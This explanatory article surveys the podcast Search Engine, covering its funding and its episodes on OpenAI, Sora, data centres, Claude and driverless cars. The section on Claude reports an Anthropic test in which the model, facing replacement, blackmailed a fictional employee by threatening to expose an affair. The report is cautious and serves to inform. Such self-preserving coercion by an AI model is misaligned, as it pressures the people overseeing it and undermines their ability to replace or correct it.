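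Audacy, an American radio company, originally distributed Search Engine in partnership with Jigsaw Productions, the film-maker Alex Gibney's documentary company. By 2025 the credits named Audacy alone as presenter. In this kind of deal, a podcast network guarantees a show an income up front and then sells its advertisements. When the contract was running out in 2025, Vogt and his colleagues approached several networks, and a "sobering" number offered much less than the show's budget. They eventually signed with a network they already worked with, evidently Audacy, which had also given them a studio.

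The rest of the money comes from Incognito Mode, the paid feed. About 2.5 percent of listeners subscribe, or some 7,000 people, assuming one listener per download of a typical episode. Vogt said in December 2025 that subscribers provided a third of the budget. The show's website puts their share at about 40 percent, and the team hopes to raise it. After the team changed subscription companies in March 2025, some subscribers couldn't get their feeds to work, and Vogt spent his Sundays for months trying to help them, though he did not know how to fix the problem.

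The website also explains the show's advertising policy. Many advertisers want a personal endorsement, in which the host tries a product and recommends it in his own voice, though the policy concedes that podcast hosts are badly placed to say which product is best. An advertiser dictates what Vogt says in the advertisement but has no say over the rest of the show, and the team promises to run a story even if it would be unpleasant for a sponsor. The rule about coverage is clear, but the policy is much less reassuring about the endorsements, which listeners hear from the same person whose reporting they trust.

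While the team was looking for a contract, several people asked whether Search Engine would become a video show and how much money it would need. Vogt said he lost a week's sleep thinking up large sums, but none of the talks went far. He told subscribers that he had nothing against video, but that he had not found a way to make it feel like Search Engine, and that his team did not think in short clips. However, new listeners now spend their time on TikTok and YouTube. A street video about the Dave and Buster's bug, made with the channel Trackstar, seemed to attract some of them. The team planned to try a separate video project while keeping Search Engine in audio.

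Vogt discussed working with less money in *Inside PJ Vogt's low budget, super successful podcast*, a March 2025 episode of Vox Media Podcast Network's *Channels with Peter Kafka*. In his introduction, Kafka said that Vogt had started again with "a lot less to work with", and that this had shaped both the company he wanted to run and the show he made. At the board meeting, Vogt said that at the height of the podcast boom, people like him could make anything they dreamed of with as many people as they could find or train. Now every new idea needs someone on a very small staff to carry it out. But the show's format is less punishing to produce, and subscribers pay for it directly.

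The two creators speak a little differently about growth. Pinnamaneni told Campside Media, in an interview about starting again, "I want to feel like any size we're at is a good size." Vogt called Search Engine a "heavy lightweight" and said he wanted it to grow enough to make ambitious work easier. The comedians Bowen Yang and Matt Rogers have optioned the show's two-part series on the Berlin nightclub Berghain for a feature film, which may bring the story to a wider audience.

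In December 2025, Vogt said the new contract and the subscribers made him feel good about the next twelve months. The 2026 schedule, which runs to 18 December, lists 30 dates for new episodes and four weeks of reruns in July. The team has also filled some of the gaps with old episodes and other people's shows. It added at least one new episode at short notice, in May, about a fund that President Trump had created with taxpayers' money.

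## How AI became a recurring subject

Search Engine released at least nine new episodes mainly about AI between December 2023 and May 2026: one in 2023, at least one in 2024, at least four in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. The count includes episodes mainly about an AI company or product, the data centres that AI runs on, or driverless cars. Each part of a series counts as one episode. The count excludes reruns, other shows' episodes, and stories in which AI plays a smaller part, such as the Dave and Buster's investigation.

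Most episodes are still about other subjects. AI accounted for about a tenth of the 43 releases, including reruns, that the podcast directory Play Podcasts lists for 2025. From January to May 2026, three of 14 new episodes were about AI. The show was still publishing on 20 November, according to Podstatus, so the total for 2026 may be higher.

### The fight over OpenAI

The first of these episodes, Search Engine's *Who should be in charge of AI?*, came out on 1 December 2023, two weeks after the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Vogt's guest was Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer and co-hosts Hard Fork. Newton had already appeared that July to discuss Elon Musk.

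The question in the title arose from OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a non-profit board controlled a for-profit company and could step in if it thought the company was becoming dangerous to society. Vogt later compared this power to "a doomsday switch". The board removed Altman, but about 90 percent of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft backed him, and he returned within five days. New directors then replaced most of the old ones.

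Vogt later said that the board had briefly judged Altman too dangerous to run the company. In public, the board made the narrower complaint that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. The board had formal authority over OpenAI, but it could not enforce its decision to remove him once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

### "Should we be worried about OpenAI?"

Vogt returned to OpenAI on 25 October 2024 in the Search Engine episode *Should we be worried about OpenAI*. He wanted to know how concerned he should be about erratic behaviour at the company leading the field. OpenAI made nobody available, so he called Newton again. Newton said the business had had an incredible year, with revenue of $300 million in August and a forecast of $11.6 billion for 2025. But the way Altman ran the company had worried people before his firing, and Newton had seen little change in it.

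They started with the agreements OpenAI had made departing employees sign. Vox had reported in May that people who refused to promise silence could lose shares they had already earned. Newton said technology companies sometimes paid senior executives for such promises but did not threaten ordinary employees in this way. Altman said he had not known about the threat and should have. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. Vogt had been confused that people working on safety kept quitting and saying almost nothing about why, and the agreements helped explain it.

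The dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice bothered him most. Johansson plays an AI companion in the film *Her*, and she had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT. Altman posted the word "her" shortly before OpenAI demonstrated a flirtatious voice that many people thought sounded like Johansson's. On Search Engine, Newton said that Altman had asked her again just before the demonstration and that she had again refused. But Johansson said in a public statement that Altman had contacted her agent two days before the demonstration, and that it came out before they could talk. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson.

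Vogt could imagine an overexcited company making this mistake, and said a podcast might do the same in its first couple of years. But OpenAI had promised to be unusually careful, and AI companies were already using other people's creative work to make their products. He heard "a kind of impunity" in the story, and it gave him "a little bit of future nausea".

Vogt and Newton next discussed a tool for detecting essays written with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had built the tool but not released it. OpenAI called its method technically promising but said it was weighing important risks. Newton relayed another possible explanation, that students would stop paying $20 a month if they could no longer cheat. Vogt said this wasn't the end of the world but was bad enough to fire a babysitter over. He did not ask what the risks were, although a detector that wrongly accused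 honest students would harm them.

The last case was Altman's personal investments. The Journal had found that he controlled holdings worth at least $2.8 billion and had borrowed against them to invest in more private companies. He owned no shares in OpenAI at the time, so his wealth depended on other businesses, some of which might make deals with OpenAI. Newton said this raised questions about conflicts of interest, but he did not describe a deal that Altman had improperly influenced. He also said nobody really thought Altman was doing any of this for the money.

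Vogt and Newton thought competition explained much of the carelessness. A company that spends longer testing a product releases it later, and may lose users and revenue to a rival that tests less. If one company drops a safeguard, the others come under pressure to follow. Newton gave ChatGPT as an example. He said OpenAI had released it because Altman feared that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to release its chatbot, Claude. Vogt concluded that the company that cared least about safety could win such a race.

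Newton then listed the senior people who had left that year, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher who went to Anthropic. Before the firing, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had written privately to Altman with concerns about his management and shared them with the board. Newton had seen nothing comparable at Google, Meta or Anthropic. His "glib answer" was that the people leaving thought Altman was the problem.

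Many of them, however, joined or started other AI companies, so their departures also added to the competition that worried Vogt and Newton. Newton compared OpenAI to Fairchild, an early chip company whose employees left to found Intel and other firms that overtook it.

A couple of years earlier, Vogt had been willing to believe that Altman might be less interested in wealth and power than most people, and perhaps the best person to look after a dangerous technology. By this point he felt he had been mistaken. Newton, whose view had barely changed, saw Altman as an entrepreneur who wanted to solve large problems and was also attracted to the power that would come from solving them.

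Vogt's answer to the question in the title was "somewhat". He found it hard to see why any AI company would succeed by being very cautious, at least without regulation. Newton went further, saying he was more or less persuaded that AI would soon be smarter than very smart humans at most things. He allowed that the people he spent time with in San Francisco might have influenced this view. He also acknowledged the sceptics who expected progress to slow after GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model. AI has improved quickly since, which favours his view over theirs.

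The rest of the conversation was about using AI despite these worries. Newton used Claude to catch errors in his column and to coach him in meditation. Vogt had asked ChatGPT for something he might not know about himself. It replied that he was always trying to put structure and time limits on things that had neither, and he thought a good friend might have told him the same. When Newton said that software had always removed drudgery, Vogt answered that people with tedious jobs would mostly notice the lost income.

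The episode was about whether to trust the company leading the AI field, and its sponsor was SAP Business AI. During one ad break, Vogt helped promote AI at work by chatting with a web designer about how AI shortened her working day. The show's policy gives sponsors no say over its reporting, and nothing in the conversation with Newton suggests that SAP had any.

### Homework and the rationalists

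The unreleased detector reminded Vogt of trying to tell a teenager not to cheat with ChatGPT. He got stuck after admitting that the teenager probably wouldn't get caught and that the teenager's friends were probably cheating too. He suspected that people still needed to be able to reason in an essay, even if they no longer needed long division.

Vogt took up the problem directly on 14 February 2025, in "What should we do about teens using AI to do their homework?" A teenager argued that he should no longer have to write essays for homework. According to the episode's description on the podcast app Metacast, Vogt then considered whether adults could force teenagers to do the work or persuade them to want to. The notes recommend *More Than Words*, John Warner's book about writing in the age of AI, and the Center for Digital Thriving. Persuasion matters because even a perfect AI detector would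 not give students a reason to write.

"How does a rationalist make a baby?", from 5 September 2025, is about rationalists, a community closer to the argument over AI risk. They try to reason more clearly and avoid common errors, and many of them have worried about advanced AI for years. The episode is not in the count because the podcast analysis site StationLM lists its topics as rationalism as a movement, leaving a religion, and making a living from sex work and online content. None of the nine AI episodes centres on AI doomers, an informal name for people who think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

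### Sora, data centres and the Forkiverse

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, on 30 September 2025. Users could put their own faces into videos and let friends or strangers use their faces too. Within days it was the most popular app in Apple's store. Vogt saw people playing with it for hours, but he felt nauseous about the future of the internet. He expected convincing fake video to make it worse, and he wondered why a company that talked about improving people's lives was making what he called junk food.

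Newton's answer, in Search Engine's *Cocomelon For Adults* (2025), was the "Facebookification" of OpenAI. He estimated that about 700 OpenAI employees had once worked at Facebook, including Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's apps. OpenAI had also introduced Pulse, a personalised daily feed, and a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. Newton contrasted this with a recent OpenAI statement that it wanted people to get things done and then stop using ChatGPT. Vogt said this was almost why he felt positive about the company, since he had never needed to limit his time on ChatGPT as he might with social media.

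Altman's explanation is better evidence of why OpenAI built Sora than the number of former Facebook employees. When someone on X mocked the app, Altman replied that OpenAI needed capital to build AI that could do science, and that it was also nice to make people smile and hopefully earn some money. A spokesperson told Vogt that Sora would bring "joy, creativity, and connection". The episode's title came from Newton's description of a different app, Meta's Vibes, which he compared to a hypnotic children's cartoon.

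Newton was confident that people would keep putting their friends into AI videos, but he would not predict whether Sora could last as a social network. Vogt ended by doubting whether journalists could prevent harm by spotting it early. He still used AI tools and often asked himself, "what do I think this technology is doing to me right now?" and whether he liked it.

Sora's heavy use of computing power led Vogt to mention forthcoming stories on data centres. These became Colossus, Pinnamaneni's two-part series from November 2025. Colossus is the name of the data centre that Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. The first part covers data centre construction, the shortage of specialised chips and the competition among companies building AI models. The second covers the debt that pays for the data centres. Companies can borrow against their chips, but newer chips may reduce the value of the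 old ones before the companies repay the loans. The series gave the show a financial reason to worry about the AI race, alongside Vogt's concerns about safety and the internet.

In January 2026, Vogt, Newton and Kevin Roose opened the Forkiverse, a small social network, to try to make a better corner of the internet. It runs on Mastodon, free software that lets separately run networks exchange posts. Newton had introduced Vogt to the idea on air about two years earlier. Search Engine had recorded good interviews with people who built this technology, but the team couldn't turn them into an episode most listeners would follow, so they decided to try the technology instead. About 10,000 people joined quickly and needed little moderation. Vogt told Dot Social that they answered one another's questions and behaved like a community rather than just an audience for his work. The network later became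 quieter, which made him want to post there more. He also enjoyed explaining how something worked, because he thought technology journalism now mostly meant documenting "the strange and scary power being wielded".

### "Mysteries of Claude"

On 27 February 2026, Vogt interviewed Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a New Yorker writer who had reported from inside Anthropic. They discussed what was going on with Claude and whether anyone could control it. According to the episode description in *Explore every episode of the podcast Search Engine*, Anthropic hired philosophers to teach its AI to be good, and in tests the AI "blackmailed a human to keep itself alive".

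In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an employee, also fictional, planned to replace Claude and was having an affair. In many runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the employee cancelled the plan, although nobody had told it to use blackmail. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

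The test showed that a model trained to be helpful and honest could choose a harmful strategy when it faced replacement. It did not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real case. The phrase "to keep itself alive" vividly describes the outcome, but the experiment could show only what Claude did, not whether it wanted to stay alive as a person does or felt anything about being replaced.

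### Driverless cars

The driverless car series, released on 23 and 26 March 2026, took a year to make. Vogt opened Search Engine's *Are you a good driver?* (2026) with jobs that machines had replaced, such as lighting street lamps, and asked whether driving would be next. He pointed out that driverless cars had depended on AI for two decades, since long before most people associated the term with chatbots.

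Much of the first part is about engineers who disagreed about risk. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, wanted to move carefully because he thought one death would matter more to the public than any statistics. His colleague Anthony Levandowski was more comfortable with risk, and eventually left to start a company that Uber bought. He later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and Uber continued without him. Levandowski did not respond to a request for an interview.

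In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Vogt said that nearly all the coverage blamed the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. He added that Uber's safety drivers had to take over more than once every 13 miles, while those at Google's project, by then called Waymo, took over once every 5,600. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Before the crash, the car spent 5.6 seconds trying to classify Herzberg and did not slow down.

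Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver, and Vogt discussed its safety record with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles, and the company had released safety data for the first 127 million. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 80 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and about 90 percent fewer that caused a serious injury. The figures are Waymo's, but Vogt said independent researchers had only small objections to the method.

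Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Human drivers cause a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, but did not appear to have caused either. If Waymo's cars caused an average of one per 100 million miles, they would have about a 14 percent chance of driving 200 million miles without causing any. Over 300 million miles, the distance some academics want to see, the chance would fall to about 5 percent, so a record of causing none would be much harder to attribute to luck.

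Vogt also covered failures that crash rates can miss. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin, and Lee wanted the company to say more about the workers who advise the cars remotely. In January a Waymo had hit a child in Santa Monica, apparently without injuring her. The company said the car had braked faster than a person could have, but two federal agencies were still investigating. Vogt concluded that the safety picture "looks pretty good", and Lee thought the case for continuing the experiment was very strong.

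This complicates what Vogt had said about OpenAI. Waymo had moved slowly and was ahead, while Uber, which had hurried, had abandoned its own car. Waymo's success shows that a cautious company can win, though perhaps only if its owner is rich enough to wait, as Google was. Don Burnette, an engineer who left with Levandowski, said the team's money had felt infinite and the team had lacked urgency until Uber became a competitor.

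Even if driverless cars are safe, it is still unclear what happens to people who drive for a living. In "The Trial of the Driverless Car", the second part of the series, Vogt went to Boston, where unions and politicians were fighting to keep the cars out. He announced the series in a newsletter headed "A new series from us and what it taught me about media bias", which appears in Reletter's *Search Engine with PJ Vogt*. In the first episode, he had raised two problems with news coverage. Reporters had blamed Uber's safety driver and largely missed the company's decisions, and individual Waymo crashes made headlines while millions of uneventful miles did not.

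### Newton and the other guides

Newton was the guest for all three episodes about OpenAI, so he could compare what the company had promised with what happened next. He also had his own reporting to draw on. But he and Vogt are friendly and often agree, and for much of the 2024 episode Newton summarises other reporters' work while Vogt reacts. None of the employees who left speaks in that episode, so listeners hear about their motives mainly from Newton. He jokes that they wanted to build AI without Altman, which may be right, but some of them could have explained their reasons better, or disagreed.

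The driverless series relies on several guides instead of one. Urmson, Burnette and Sebastian Thrun, who helped start the work at Google, describe their own decisions, and Lee assesses the results separately. Urmson also corrects the story that the team had split into two camps, recalling that "Team Anthony" was pretty much just Anthony.
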